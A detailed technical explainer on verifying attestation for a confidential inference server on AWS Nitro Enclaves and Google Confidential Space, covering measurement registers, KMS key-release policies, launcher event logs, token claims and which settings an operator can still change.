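The document uses CBOR, a compact binary format that can represent the same kinds of data as JSON. Around it is a COSE_Sign1 structure, from a standard for signing CBOR data. This is a list of four items: a header that specifies the signature algorithm, a second header that Nitro leaves empty, the document, and a 96-byte signature. AWS gives the order of the checks:

1. Decode the CBOR and map it to the four-item structure.
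2. Extract the attestation document. AWS's detailed guide adds that the verifier should check here that every mandatory field is present and has the right type and length.
3. Check the chain of certificates from `certificate`, through `cabundle`, to AWS's root certificate.
4. Check the document's signature with the public key in `certificate`.

After that, the verifier compares the PCRs, the nonce and the timestamp with what it expects.

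Step 4 doesn't prevent forgery without step 3. An attacker could write a document with all the approved PCR values, sign it with their own key, and include a certificate for that key. The signature would pass step 4, but the document would fail step 3 because the certificate doesn't lead to AWS's root, which the verifier must get from a trusted source. `cabundle` starts with a copy of the root, but an attacker could replace that too. Gonzalez's sample code in *Validating attestation documents produced by AWS Nitro Enclaves* skips this copy and reads the root from a separate file. AWS publishes the root's fingerprint, which begins `64:1A:03:21`, so that people can check their copy.

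The root certificate lasts 30 years, but the signing key's certificate expires three hours after AWS issues it. AWS tells verifiers not to check lists of revoked certificates, so the short lifetime is the main limit on the use of a stolen signing key.

Gonzalez's code turns off the date check on certificates, although the article lists expiry among the things to verify. Developers who copy the code should turn the check back on, because a verifier with neither the date check nor a nonce would accept a document of any age. AWS's specification also shows the tag 18 in front of the structure, but Gonzalez found that the Nitro Secure Module leaves it out, so a parser that requires the tag would reject genuine documents.

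### Registers that the enclave fills while it runs

An enclave can also record measurements after launch. *AWS Nitro Secure Module (NSM) device* (Chowdhury, 2024) describes an emulated module with 32 registers, numbered 0 to 31. According to QEMU's *machine/nitro-enclave*, the first 16 are reserved and locked from boot, which leaves PCR16 to PCR31 for the application. These details come from the emulator, but Trail of Bits confirms that the real driver lets enclaves extend and lock additional registers.

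Software extends a register by sending the module the register's number and the data to add. A separate request locks the register, after which the emulated module rejects any further change with a read-only error. Turnkey publishes a copy of the module's list of requests, which includes no request to unlock or reset a register.

This can close the gap left by settings that come from outside the image. Suppose the inference server fetches its prompt-logging setting from the parent instance. It could extend PCR16 with `LOG_PROMPTS=0`, lock the register, and only then accept prompts. The verifier would expect

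PCR16 = SHA384(0⁴⁸ | "LOG_PROMPTS=0")

and would reject a server that had received `LOG_PROMPTS=1`. The same method could cover a hash of downloaded model weights.

A verifier can trust PCR16 only if PCR0 shows that the right server filled it, because a different server could report a false setting. The server must also lock the register. The attestation document lists only locked registers, so a verifier should treat a missing PCR16 as a failure. Code inside the enclave that reads a register directly should also check that it is locked, as Trail of Bits advises, because other code might still extend an unlocked one.

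The server could put the same setting in user data instead, but software supplies new user data with each request. An attacker who took over the server after startup couldn't change a locked register, but could put `LOG_PROMPTS=0` in the next document's user data whatever the real setting was.

### Releasing a key through KMS

A verifier doesn't have to write all these checks itself. KMS can verify attestation documents and release a key only to an approved enclave. Suppose the owner of the inference server's model has encrypted the weights with a data key, and has encrypted that data key with a key in KMS. The KMS key has a policy that controls who may use it. This statement, adapted from examples by AWS, allows decryption only by an enclave with the right measurements:

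```json
{
  "Sid": "Release model key to enclave",
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": {
    "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::123456789012:role/Webserver"
  },
  "Action": "kms:Decrypt",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "7fb5c55b...",
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR1": "235c9e60...",
      "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR2": "0f0ac32c...",
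      "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR3": "78fce75d..."
    }
  }
}
```

A real policy needs all 96 hexadecimal characters of each value. All four values must match, and the request must use credentials for the `Webserver` role. According to AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, a policy can also test registers that the application defines, so the owner could add a condition on PCR16. The `ImageSha384` condition tests what AWS calls the image digest, which is PCR0, not the digest of the container image.

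The enclave gets the data key in these steps:

1. It generates an RSA key pair and requests an attestation document that contains the public key.
2. It sends KMS the encrypted data key and puts the document in a field called `Recipient`.
3. KMS checks AWS's signature on the document, confirms that the document is no more than five minutes old, and compares the PCRs with the policy.
4. KMS decrypts the data key and encrypts it again for the enclave's public key. It returns the result in a field called `CiphertextForRecipient` and leaves the usual plaintext field empty.
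5. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, and then decrypts the weights.

The parent instance may carry both messages, but it can't read the data key. KMS supports this kind of reply for five operations: decrypting data, deriving a shared secret, and generating a data key, a key pair or random bytes. The enclave has to use RSA here because AWS's *RecipientInfo* allows only one encryption algorithm, `RSAES_OAEP_SHA_256`. Trail of Bits advised against using RSA for the document's public key where developers have a choice.

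Encrypting the reply keeps it secret but doesn't show that it came from KMS. KMS ignores the nonce and user data, and nothing ties the attestation document to the rest of the request. Trail of Bits describes how an attacker who controls the enclave's traffic can take the public key from the document, encrypt their own data key with it, and send the result back as the reply. In the example, the operator could then supply weights encrypted with that data key, and the server would load them. The enclave can prevent this by itself opening a TLS connection to KMS and checking KMS's certificate against an Amazon root certificate in the measured image. Trail of Bits also found vulnerabilities in AWS's own C library for these requests that let the parent attack the enclave, and recommends against using it.

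The rest of the key policy matters as much as the attestation conditions. In an example from Trail of Bits, one statement requires the right PCR0, but another gives the account's root principal full access to the key. The second statement lets the account's administrators grant access to any role, although it appears to cover only the root user, and KMS wouldn't require an attestation document from a role given access this way.

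An outside user has a harder problem, because the operator could change the policy after the user checks it. The operator can add a statement that forbids anyone from editing the policy, but AWS Support can restore access to a key that its owner can no longer manage. Trail of Bits knows of no public log that would show such changes to users.

### Debug mode

In debug mode, the hypervisor passes the enclave's console output to the parent instance, according to QEMU's *AWS Nitro Enclaves*. This helps developers find faults, but it also lets the operator read any prompts or error details that the inference server prints to the console.

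The software may be identical with debug mode on or off, so its ordinary PCR values would not distinguish the two modes, but a debug enclave can be recognized by its all-zero registers.

A debug enclave's attestation documents still have a valid AWS signature. A verifier that checked the signature and certificates but not the PCRs would accept any program, in debug or normal mode. A verifier that treated a PCR value of zero as "not set" and skipped the comparison would also accept any program in debug mode.

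A policy can also admit debug enclaves explicitly. Anjuna's *Updating the KMS policy to authorize AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a guide from a company that sells enclave software, tells developers to enter 96 zeros for PCR0 while testing and warns them never to let debug enclaves reach production secrets. If the statement with the zeros stayed in the production policy, anyone able to use the approved role could run their own program in a debug enclave and request the data key from KMS. Adding a second statement with the real PCR0 wouldn't help, because KMS needs only one statement to allow the request.

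A PCR8 of zero does not by itself show that an enclave is in debug mode. QEMU's emulator extends that register only when it finds a signature, so an unsigned image in normal mode also has a PCR8 of zero. To exclude debug mode, a verifier should require the real value of PCR0.

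## How does a container's digest get into a Confidential Space token?

The launcher, the program in Google's operating system that downloads the container, writes the image digest to an event log and extends a register with a hash of the entry before starting the container. Later, an attestation service checks the log against the signed register and copies the digest into the token. The verifier can trust that digest only if the launcher is the one Google published, so the measurements have to begin with the firmware.

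### From the firmware to the container

An operator starts the inference server by creating a virtual machine from a Confidential Space image and giving it the address of the container image. According to Google Cloud, the machine then goes through these steps:

1. Google's virtual firmware starts and measures the bootloaders, called shim and GRUB. The customer cannot turn these measurements off.
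2. GRUB measures the files it reads, the commands it executes and the kernel's command line, and then starts the kernel.
3. The kernel mounts a read-only partition with the operating system's files. The command line contains the hash that this partition must match.
4. The launcher starts from another read-only partition. It reads its settings from the metadata server, a Google service that gives each virtual machine the values its operator has chosen.
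5. The launcher downloads the container image.
6. It measures the image and the settings.
7. It starts the container.

The measurements go into the registers of a virtual TPM. A machine with Intel TDX, a processor feature that isolates virtual machines, has a second set of registers that the TDX hardware and its software maintain. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* lists both sets, and these are the entries that matter most here:

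| What the machine measures | Virtual TPM | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | PCR 0 (version only) | MRTD |
| Secure Boot settings | PCR 7 | RTMR[0] |
| Bootloaders | PCR 4 | RTMR[1] |
| Kernel | PCR 9 | RTMR[2] |
| Kernel command line | PCR 8 | RTMR[2] |
| Container and its settings | PCR 13 | RTMR[3] |

In Confidential Space, PCR 0 records a firmware version number, currently 2, and a code for the type of hardware protection. Unlike Nitro's PCR0, which covers everything the enclave boots, it doesn't cover the whole firmware. Google leaves out the hash of the firmware file because every new virtual machine gets the latest firmware, and a harmless update would otherwise make verification fail. PCR 0 also differs between two virtual machines with the same image, so nobody can publish a single expected value for it. On TDX, MRTD covers the firmware itself.

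The operator controls the disk and can rewrite it while the machine is running, so hashing the operating system once at boot would not be enough. A kernel feature called dm-verity checks the data at every read instead. When Google builds the image, its tools split the partition into blocks, hash each block, and then hash the hashes in groups until only one is left, the root hash. For a partition with four blocks and groups of two, this would be

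root hash = H( H(H(b₁) | H(b₂)) | H(H(b₃) | H(b₄)) )

When the kernel reads b₃, it hashes the block, combines the result with the stored hashes of the other blocks, and compares the outcome with the root hash. If someone has changed the block, the values differ and the read fails. The root hash is on the kernel command line, which GRUB measures into PCR 8. The value of PCR 8 therefore depends on the contents of every file on the partition, including files the kernel has not read yet.

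According to Google Cloud, dm-verity also protects the launcher's partition. The chain of trust holds only if that partition's root hash comes from a measured source too. Google says the machine measures all programs and their configuration files before running them.

The BootHole attack shows why the order of measuring and running matters. It uses a malformed copy of GRUB's configuration file, `grub.cfg`, to take control of GRUB. On Confidential Space, GRUB measures the file before processing it. The attacker's code may still take over, but by then the malformed file's hash is in PCR 9 and the code can't remove it, so attestation fails.

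### Why the launcher has to be genuine

A virtual TPM extends PCR 13 with whatever value it receives, because it can't inspect the container itself. Suppose an operator modified the launcher to run a prompt-logging server but send the TPM the digest of the approved one. PCR 13 and the event log would be identical to those of a machine running the approved server. The operator wouldn't need a launcher at all, because an administrator on an ordinary Linux virtual machine can extend PCR 13 with any events they like.

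PCR 13 is therefore useful as evidence only together with the boot registers. Modifying the launcher changes the contents of its partition, which changes the root hash and, in turn, the boot measurements. The attestation service compares those measurements with those of the images Google has approved. PCR16 on Nitro depends on PCR0 in the same way.

A genuine launcher will still run the wrong container if the operator specifies it, subject to any limits in the author's launch policy. If the operator changes the image address to point to the prompt-logging server, the launcher downloads and starts that server. But it also measures the server's digest, so the verifier receives the wrong value and withholds the prompts.

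The measured digest must also match the files that run. The launcher downloads the image over an encrypted connection, which stops an attacker on the network from swapping it. It stores the files on an encrypted, integrity-protected partition, using a new key that the machine creates at each boot. Google acknowledges that an attacker could replace part of the disk with an older encrypted version of the same part and still pass the integrity check, but considers this attack highly complex. The production image also disables remote login, startup scripts and Google's management agents, so the operator has no ordinary way to reach the launcher while it runs.

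Including the digest in the token does not keep the image secret. Google tells workload authors to assume anyone can view the image, so any private model weights in a layer should be encrypted.

### What the launcher records

Google publishes the launcher's source code in the Go programming language. According to pkg.go.dev's *agent* (2022), a page on Go's documentation website, the part that handles attestation has two operations. `MeasureEvent` records an event, and `Attest` collects the evidence and sends it to the attestation service. pkg.go.dev's *cel* (2025) lists eleven types of event, most of which correspond to a claim in the token:

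| Code | Event | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Image reference (the image's address) | `image_reference` |
| 1 | Image digest | `image_digest` |
| 2 | Restart policy | `restart_policy` |
| 3 | Image ID | `image_id` |
| 4 | Argument | `args` |
| 5 | Environment variable | `env` |
| 6 | Argument set by the operator | `cmd_override` |
| 7 | Environment variable set by the operator | `env_override` |
| 8 | Launch separator | none |
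| 9 | Memory monitoring | `monitoring_enabled` |
| 10 | GPU mode | `cc_mode` |

Events 4 and 5 record all the arguments and variables in effect, and events 6 and 7 repeat the ones that came from the operator. The launch separator marks the end of the launch, so the attestation service can tell launch events from anything that software adds to the register later. The separator is empty if the launch succeeded and contains an error message if it failed.

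The list can change. A December 2024 version of the same code, pkg.go.dev's *coscel* (2024), does not include the GPU event. Anyone who replays a log with their own software therefore needs a recent copy of the library that defines these events, Google's *go-tpm-tools* (2026), which reached version 0.4.9 in June 2026.

All eleven types go into PCR 13, or into RTMR[3] on a machine with TDX. The TDX log lists RTMR[3] as register 4 because the log's numbering starts with MRTD at 0. A parser that used 4 as the RTMR index would look for RTMR[4], which does not exist.

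An event consists of its code (one byte), the length of its content (four bytes) and the content itself. The launcher wraps this in an outer record with the code 80, which marks events from Google's operating system, and hashes the whole record:

d = H( 80 | length | code | length | content )

The content for the image digest is `sha256:` followed by 64 hexadecimal characters, which takes 71 bytes. Adding its code and length makes 76 bytes, and adding the outer record's code and length makes 81.

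The codes and lengths provide the domain separation that Nitro's formulas lack. Passing `LOG_PROMPTS=0` as an argument, which the server would ignore, produces a different hash from setting it as an environment variable. An attacker also can't move a character from the end of one event to the start of the next without changing both hashes.

### Replaying the log

Suppose the log for the inference server contains these eight events. A real log would have more, for standard variables such as `PATH`.

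| i | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image reference | `registry.example/inference-server:v1` |
| 2 | Image digest | `sha256:5d1e...` |
| 3 | Restart policy | `Never` |
| 4 | Image ID | `sha256:a07c...` |
| 5 | Argument | `/app/serve` |
| 6 | Argument | `--model=model-a` |
| 7 | Environment variable | `LOG_PROMPTS=0` |
| 8 | Launch separator | (empty) |

Let dᵢ be the hash of event i. The register starts as a string of zeros, R₀, and each event extends it:

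Rᵢ = H( Rᵢ₋₁ | dᵢ )

PCR 13 therefore ends up with the value R₈. To attest, the launcher obtains a quote, a signed statement of the register values, from the virtual TPM. It sends this to the attestation service with the log of its own events and a separate log of the boot. The service, Google Cloud Attestation, can then check the container's events as follows:

1. Check the signature on the quote.
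2. Hash the content of each event and compare the result with the dᵢ in the log.
3. Repeat the extend operations with those hashes, and compare the final value with PCR 13 in the quote.
4. Copy the contents of the events into claims.

In Google's library, the function `VerifyDigests` does step 2 and `Replay` does step 3. Both steps are necessary. Suppose the operator started the server with `LOG_PROMPTS=1` and then managed to submit a log in which event 7 was `LOG_PROMPTS=0`. If the operator kept the original d₇, step 2 would fail, but step 3 would succeed because it uses only the hashes. If the operator recalculated d₇ to match the new text, step 2 would succeed, but step 3 would fail. Deleting event 7 would also make step 3 fail.

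The boot log contains some text that no hash covers, so the documentation on pkg.go.dev marks as untrusted both the types of boot events and the names of the files that GRUB reads. An attacker could name a malicious file `grub.cfg`, so the service has to recognise files by their hashes.

The service can misread a correct log if it parses the log differently from the operating system, just as `describe-eif` and the hypervisor can parse a Nitro image file differently. Google's example is a kernel command line that contains `c='3,d=e'`. The kernel might treat this as one setting, while a poorly written parser might split it at the comma and find two. The service avoids the problem by treating the whole command line as a single string.

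### The missing log of April 2024

Developers once accidentally dropped this log from attestations while reorganising the launcher's code, according to alexmwu (2024) in *Fix bug dropping CEL in launcher attestations*. A new test showed that the launcher still produced an attestation, but with a blank image reference, a blank digest and no arguments. The project merged the fix on 13 April 2024.

It is unclear whether any customer ran the faulty code. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* lists one production image from 28 February 2024 and the next from 22 April, after the fix. The February image could have had the fault only if the developers had reorganised the code by then.

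A verifier that required the right digest would have rejected a blank one. The inference server would not have received its key, but nothing would have leaked. A verifier that checked only the operating system would have been dangerous, because it would have accepted a token that identified no container.

### Reading the token

An attestation token has a header (which specifies the signing algorithm), a set of claims, and a signature. The claims below describe the inference server. They are adapted from a Google Cloud sample, with invented values, and leave out the issuer, the virtual machine's identity and some other details.

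```json
{
  "aud": "model-owner",
  "iat": 1786406400,
  "exp": 1786410000,
  "eat_nonce": ["9f2c61d07be4a358"],
  "hwmodel": "GCP_INTEL_TDX",
  "swname": "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE",
  "swversion": ["260701"],
  "dbgstat": "disabled-since-boot",
  "submods": {
    "confidential_space": {
      "support_attributes": ["LATEST", "STABLE", "USABLE"]
    },
    "container": {
      "image_reference": "registry.example/inference-server:v1",
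      "image_digest": "sha256:5d1e...",
      "image_id": "sha256:a07c...",
      "image_signatures": [{
        "key_id": "c49b...",
        "signature": "MEUC...",
        "signature_algorithm": "ECDSA_P256_SHA256"
      }],
      "restart_policy": "Never",
      "args": ["/app/serve", "--model=model-a"],
      "env": {"LOG_PROMPTS": "0"}
    }
  }
}
```

The user should compare `image_digest` with the manifest digest that the author published. An author who publishes an image for several processor types also has an index digest, and can most easily find out which digest to publish by running the image once and reading the token.

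`image_id` is the hash of the configuration file. It also identifies the program's files, because the configuration contains hashes of the uncompressed layers. `image_reference` is the address from which the launcher downloaded the image. In Google's sample, this address ends in a tag, `nginx:latest`, so it identifies very little by itself.

An author can also sign the image, and `image_signatures` lists the signatures. Each entry includes a `key_id`, the SHA-256 hash of the public key. Google added support for signatures in November 2023, according to its *Confidential Space release notes*. The launcher has no event type for signatures and doesn't need one, because a signature covers the image digest and the service can check it against the digest in the log.

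Checking `key_id` instead of the digest has the same advantages and drawbacks as checking PCR8 on Nitro, including the risk of rollback. When customers use these tokens to access AWS resources, the tags that AWS policies test contain either the digest or the key IDs, according to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, so one policy can't require both.

The other claims describe the machine. `hwmodel` gives the type of hardware protection: `GCP_AMD_SEV`, `GCP_AMD_SEV_ES`, `GCP_INTEL_TDX` or `GCP_SHIELDED_VM`. A Shielded VM has measured boot but no memory encryption, so a verifier should require one of the other values. `swname` is `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE` if the operating system is a Confidential Space image that passed validation, and otherwise `GCE`, short for Google Compute Engine. `swversion` is the version of that image. Google gives its format as a four-digit year, a month and a counter,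 but the version in Google's sample is `240500`, with a two-digit year. `secboot` is always true, so checking it adds nothing.

The token claims that Google lists include no register values. Unlike on Nitro, the user receives only the attestation service's conclusions and can't repeat the replay. In Birkholz and colleagues' terms, the service is the verifier and the user is the relying party. Since image 260500, released in May 2026, a workload on a TDX machine can request a token from Intel's attestation service instead of Google's.

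### Requesting a token

The launcher fetches a default token every hour for use with Google Cloud's own access controls. Since December 2023, a workload has also been able to request tokens for anyone else. For a user of the inference server, the exchange goes like this:

1. The user sends the server a nonce.
2. The server adds an audience, which is the name of the party the token is for, and passes the request to the launcher through a local socket.
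3. The launcher collects the evidence and sends it to the attestation service.
4. The service signs a token with the audience and nonce, and the launcher and server pass it back to the user.
5. The user checks the signature, expiry time, audience, nonce and other claims.

The server chooses the audience because a dishonest user might otherwise request a token addressed to the model's owner and use it to ask for the key to the weights. A token can contain up to six nonces. Google's documentation gives their allowed length as 10 to 74 bytes on one page and 8 to 88 bytes on another, so a nonce of 10 to 74 bytes satisfies both.

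As on Nitro, a nonce alone does not stop someone relaying the traffic from forwarding genuine evidence and then reading the prompts. The token has no field for a public key, so Google recommends tying the nonce to the TLS connection instead. The user and server first set up the connection, and both derive the same value from its secret keys. The server then requests a token with that value as the nonce, and the user checks that it matches the value they derived. An attacker in the middle would have separate connections to the user and the server, so the values would not match.

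To check the signature on an OIDC token, the user downloads Google's current public keys. For a PKI token, the user checks the chain of certificates in the token's header against a root certificate saved earlier. The PKI method requires less contact with Google, so the user reveals their network address to Google less often.

The header of Google's sample token specifies HS256, an algorithm in which the signer and the checker share one secret key. Developers should not copy this header. Google lists RS256, which uses a public key, as the algorithm for its OIDC tokens, and its sample code for PKI tokens rejects any other algorithm. The sample token expires one hour after the service issues it.

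### An exact container on an approved operating system

The token identifies the container down to the last byte but the operating system only by name, version and support status. There is no claim with a hash of the kernel. A verifier could require a particular `swversion`, but that is a label from Google, and Google released seven images between January and August 2026. Google recommends that verifiers check `support_attributes` instead:

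| Attribute | Meaning | How long an image keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| `LATEST` | Newest image | About one month |
| `STABLE` | Google supports it and monitors it for vulnerabilities | About six months |
| `USABLE` | Still runs, but is out of support if it has no other attribute | No limit given |
| `EXPERIMENTAL` | Has preview features, for testing only | No limit given |

An image with `LATEST` also has `STABLE` and `USABLE`, and an image with `STABLE` also has `USABLE`. A policy that requires only `USABLE` therefore also accepts old, unsupported images. Google recommends requiring `STABLE`.

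Because the verifier accepts the operating system by class, security updates are much easier than on Nitro. If Google fixes a flaw in the kernel, the operator creates a new virtual machine with the updated image, and the inference server's digest and the verifier's check stay the same. On Nitro, the author would have to publish new PCR values. Google can also remove `STABLE` early if it discovers a critical vulnerability. Verifiers that require it then reject the image when they next receive a new token, without changing their policies.

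The drawback is that Google decides which operating systems the verifier accepts. A new image marked `STABLE` passes the check on the day of its release, even if no one outside Google has examined it. A user of the inference server who wanted to approve each kernel could list the acceptable versions, but would still rely on Google to say which kernel each version number refers to.

From 1 April 2027, Google will remove `STABLE` from images when their six months are over, which could interrupt long-running servers. For example, Google announced image 260701 on 10 August 2026, so its six months end in February 2027 and it should lose the attribute when the rule takes effect in April. If the inference server is still running on that image, it can then no longer get a token that satisfies a check for `STABLE`. An existing virtual machine keeps its old image, so the operator needs to create a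 new machine before April, and at least every six months. A check for `LATEST` would require a new machine every month.

After the attribute is lost, a server can still use secrets it already has, such as the key to the model weights, because someone checks the attribute only when examining a token. A user who requests a new token for each session would notice the change, but a user who checked the server only once, before the change, would not.

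### Production and debug images

Google publishes a production and a debug version of each operating system image. The debug version allows remote login and gives the operator root access, or full control of the machine. The operator can then read the inference server's memory, including the prompts.

When the same container runs on the production and debug images, `image_digest` is the same, and `swname` is `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE` on both. However, `dbgstat` is `disabled-since-boot` for a production image and `enabled` for a debug image. Debug images also have no support attributes. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) found that the production image turns off remote login through the kernel command line. GRUB measures that line, so the attestation service can tell the two images apart.

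A debug machine is easier to admit by mistake in Confidential Space than on Nitro, where a debug enclave reports only zeros. A verifier that checked only `image_digest` and `swname` would send the prompts to a debug machine, which the operator can read. Requiring either `STABLE` or the production value of `dbgstat` prevents this. Policies from before March 2023 need particular care, because `swversion` then distinguished the production and debug versions, and Google has since changed its meaning.

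The owner of the model can put all of these checks into one condition. In Google Cloud, the condition belongs in a workload identity pool, which exchanges the attestation token for a token that Google's key service accepts:

```
assertion.swname == 'CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE' &&
assertion.dbgstat == 'disabled-since-boot' &&
assertion.hwmodel == 'GCP_INTEL_TDX' &&
'STABLE' in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes &&
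assertion.submods.container.image_digest == 'sha256:5d1e...'
```

This condition accepts only the author's image running on a supported production system with TDX. It does not check `args` or `env`, so it would also accept the same image with `LOG_PROMPTS=1`.

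## Which settings can the operator still change in Confidential Space?

By default, the operator can't change the inference server's command or its environment variables. The image's author can permit particular changes by adding labels to it, and the token then shows any change to the command or environment. Some other settings never appear in the token, so a verifier has to work out from the labels what the operator could have done with them.

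### How the author sets limits

The operator configures a Confidential Space machine with metadata variables, which are named values attached to the virtual machine. This command, shortened from an example in Google Cloud's *Deploy workloads*, tries to start the server with prompt logging turned on:

```
gcloud compute instances create inference-vm \
    --confidential-compute-type=TDX \
    --image-project=confidential-space-images \
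    --image-family=confidential-space \
    --metadata="^~^tee-image-reference=registry.example/inference-server:v1~tee-env-LOG_PROMPTS=1"
```

The characters `^~^` make `~` the separator between variables, because the values may contain commas.

The launcher won't run the server with this setting unless the image has a matching launch policy, a label with which the author permits the operator to change something. This line in the Dockerfile would permit it:

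```
LABEL "tee.launch_policy.allow_env_override"="LOG_PROMPTS"
```

Labels are part of the image's configuration, so the image digest covers them. If an operator added this line to a copy of the image, the copy would have a different digest and the verifier would reject it. The token's claims don't include the labels, but a verifier can download the image by its digest and read them there, which it needs to do only once per digest.

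The finished image shows all the labels in force, but its Dockerfile may not. A Docker image inherits the labels of its base image, so a base image built for testing could give the server a permissive launch policy that doesn't appear in the server's own Dockerfile. If the finished image is private, an outside user can't inspect it and has to trust what its author says about the labels.

The launcher ignores labels it doesn't recognise, according to the GoDoc documentation for an early version of its code. If a label is misspelled, the default therefore applies. This is safe for most settings, because the launcher forbids them by default.

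### The operator's variables

The table combines variables from Google Cloud's *Workload metadata variables*, labels from its *Create and customize workloads*, and claims from its *Attestation assertions*. The table omits the prefix `tee.launch_policy.` from label names.

| Variable | What it changes | Label | Without the label | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tee-cmd` | The command (CMD) | `allow_cmd_override` | Forbidden | `cmd_override`, `args` |
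| `tee-env-NAME` | An environment variable | `allow_env_override` | Forbidden | `env_override`, `env` |
| `tee-mount` | Adds empty folders in memory | `allow_mount_destinations` | Forbidden | None |
| `tee-added-capabilities` | Adds Linux privileges | `allow_capabilities` | Forbidden | None |
| `tee-cgroup-ns` | Gives the container access to its resource controls | `allow_cgroups` | Forbidden | None |
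| `tee-container-log-redirect` | Copies the program's output to the operator's logs | `log_redirect` | Debug images only | None |
| `tee-monitoring-memory-enable` | Reports memory use | `monitoring_memory_allow` | Debug images only | `monitoring_enabled` |
| `tee-nonroot-container` | Removes the container's root privileges on the machine | `nonroot_container` | Operator chooses | None |
| `tee-restart-policy` | Whether the workload restarts after it stops | None | Operator chooses | `restart_policy` |
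| `tee-impersonate-service-accounts` | Cloud identities the workload can use | None | Operator chooses | `google_service_accounts` |
| `tee-signed-image-repos` | Where to look for image signatures | None | Operator chooses | `image_signatures` |
| `tee-install-gpu-driver` | Installs NVIDIA's confidential GPU driver | None | Operator chooses | `nvidia_gpu.cc_mode` |
| `tee-dev-shm-size-kb` | Size of shared memory | None | Operator chooses | None |

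The table omits three more variables. `tee-image-reference`, the only one that every operator must set, gives the address of the container image. The token identifies the image that the launcher found there. `ita-api-key` and `ita-region` are for operators who use Intel's attestation service instead of Google's.

An operator who sets only the image address gets the author's command and environment, with no restarts, no log redirection and no memory monitoring.

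### Changes that need the author's permission

`tee-cmd` replaces the image's command but not its entrypoint, and Google lists no variable that replaces the entrypoint. The inference server's entrypoint is `/app/serve`, so even if the author allowed command overrides, the operator could only change that program's arguments. If the author had instead set no entrypoint and put the whole line `/app/serve --model=model-a` in the command for Nitro, reusing that Dockerfile in Confidential Space with command overrides allowed would let the operator start any program in the image, including a shell.

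The permission for environment variables is narrower because the author lists each permitted name. The author can only allow or forbid changes to the command as a whole, so an operator who may change `--model` may also add any other argument that the server accepts.

The labels for logs and memory monitoring can each be set to `never`, `debugonly` or `always`. The default, `debugonly`, blocks both on a production machine and allows them on a debug machine, where the operator already has root access. A verifier that rejects debug images can therefore accept this default without added risk.

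If the author permits a change to the command, the environment or memory monitoring, a verifier can see in the token whether the operator made it. The token has no claim for mounts, added capabilities, control group access or log redirection. For example, if the author sets `log_redirect` to `always` to make faults easier to diagnose, the operator can collect everything the server prints, and the user gets the same token whether or not the operator does so. A verifier should assume the operator has used any of these four permissions that the author grants.

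If the image's author permits mounts, the operator can use `tee-mount` to hide files in the image. The setting can only add an empty in-memory folder and can't bring in files from outside, but mounting that folder over an existing one hides the files there. Suppose the server reads a list of blocked topics from `/app/config` and runs without restrictions if it finds no list. If the author permits mounts at `/app/config`, the operator can hide the list, even though the image digest still covers it. Authors should therefore permit mounts only at folders that are empty in the image.

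Linux divides the root user's power into separate privileges called capabilities. One of Google's examples adds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which covers a wide range of administrative operations. An added capability gives more power to anyone who takes over the server through a malicious request, which the operator could send as easily as any user. The capability itself doesn't let the operator into the container.

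### Changes the operator can always make, but not secretly

No label limits the restart policy, but the verifier can require `restart_policy` to be `Never`. This is weak protection for a program that should run only once, since the operator could run it again on a second machine. For an inference server, automatic restarts are useful and do little harm. According to Google Cloud, the launcher restarts the whole virtual machine, so the server starts afresh.

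A service account is an identity that a program uses to access cloud resources. The operator attaches one to the machine and can list others for the workload to use, if the operator has permission to impersonate them. The usual condition checks that a particular account is `in` the claim `google_service_accounts`, but it doesn't exclude additional accounts. A verifier who wants to exclude them has to compare the whole list.

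The operator also chooses where the launcher looks for image signatures, but can't forge them. If the operator leaves this setting out, `image_signatures` is empty, and a verifier that requires a signature rejects the workload.

The GPU driver setting has mattered for production servers since 29 April 2026, when Google made NVIDIA's H100 generally available in Confidential Space (Google Cloud, 2026). To confirm that the GPU is protected, a verifier should require `cc_mode` to be `ON`. The value `DEVTOOLS` means the GPU runs in a similar mode with its protections disabled.

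The operator sets some options in the command that creates the machine rather than through metadata variables. The token shows whether the machine uses the production or debug image, as well as its hardware protection, project and zone.

### Changes that no claim records

No label or claim covers the size of shared memory, which processes can use to exchange data. The operator can make it too small for the server, or so large that it uses up the machine's memory. Either could crash the server, but the operator can already stop the server by switching off the machine.

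The operator can cause the same problem by choosing a small machine or a large disk, and Google lists no claim for either. Confidential Space keeps the disk's integrity data in memory, at about 1% of the disk's size, so a 10 TB disk needs about 100 GB of memory. Google Cloud also disables swap, which would let the machine move some memory to disk. The author should therefore make sure the server doesn't print prompts or leave a key exposed when it runs out of memory.

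Non-root mode affects security more directly. In 2025, Pey and colleagues found that root inside the container was also root on the virtual machine, so an attacker who broke out of the container would control the whole machine. They rated the risk low because each machine runs only one container, and an attacker inside that container can already reach the confidential data. They still recommended separating the two sets of users. Google has since done this with non-root mode, added in image 261001 (October 2026, going by its number). The mode maps user numbers 0 to 65535 inside the container to unprivileged numbers from 100000 upwards on the machine. It is off by default, and the operator decides whether to use it unless the author requires it.

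The launcher's code matches Google's documentation on most of these gaps. *Add tempfs experiment and gate mounting behind it* (Krstic, 2024) shows that the launcher reads the mounts and the shared memory size from the operator's metadata. None of the eleven event types in the launcher's log records these two settings, added capabilities, control group access or log redirection, so the attestation service has no event to copy into a claim. Non-root mode is newer than that list of event types, so the launcher may now log it, but Google documents no claim for it.

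Krstic's change also put both features behind an experiment flag, a switch that turns new launcher features on or off. According to Pey and colleagues, a separate program in the operating system receives these flags over HTTP, and the launcher applies them if the workload has authorised this. Google documents no launch policy for that authorisation and no claim for the flags. The risk is limited because a flag can only turn on code already in the measured launcher.

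### What happens to a forbidden change

If the operator sets an environment variable that the author hasn't allowed, the launcher most likely refuses to start the container, though Google's documentation is ambiguous. According to Google Cloud, such variables "won't be set", which suggests that the launcher ignores them and starts the container anyway. Google Cloud's *Launch policies* describes the labels as overriding the operator's variables, which could describe either behavior.

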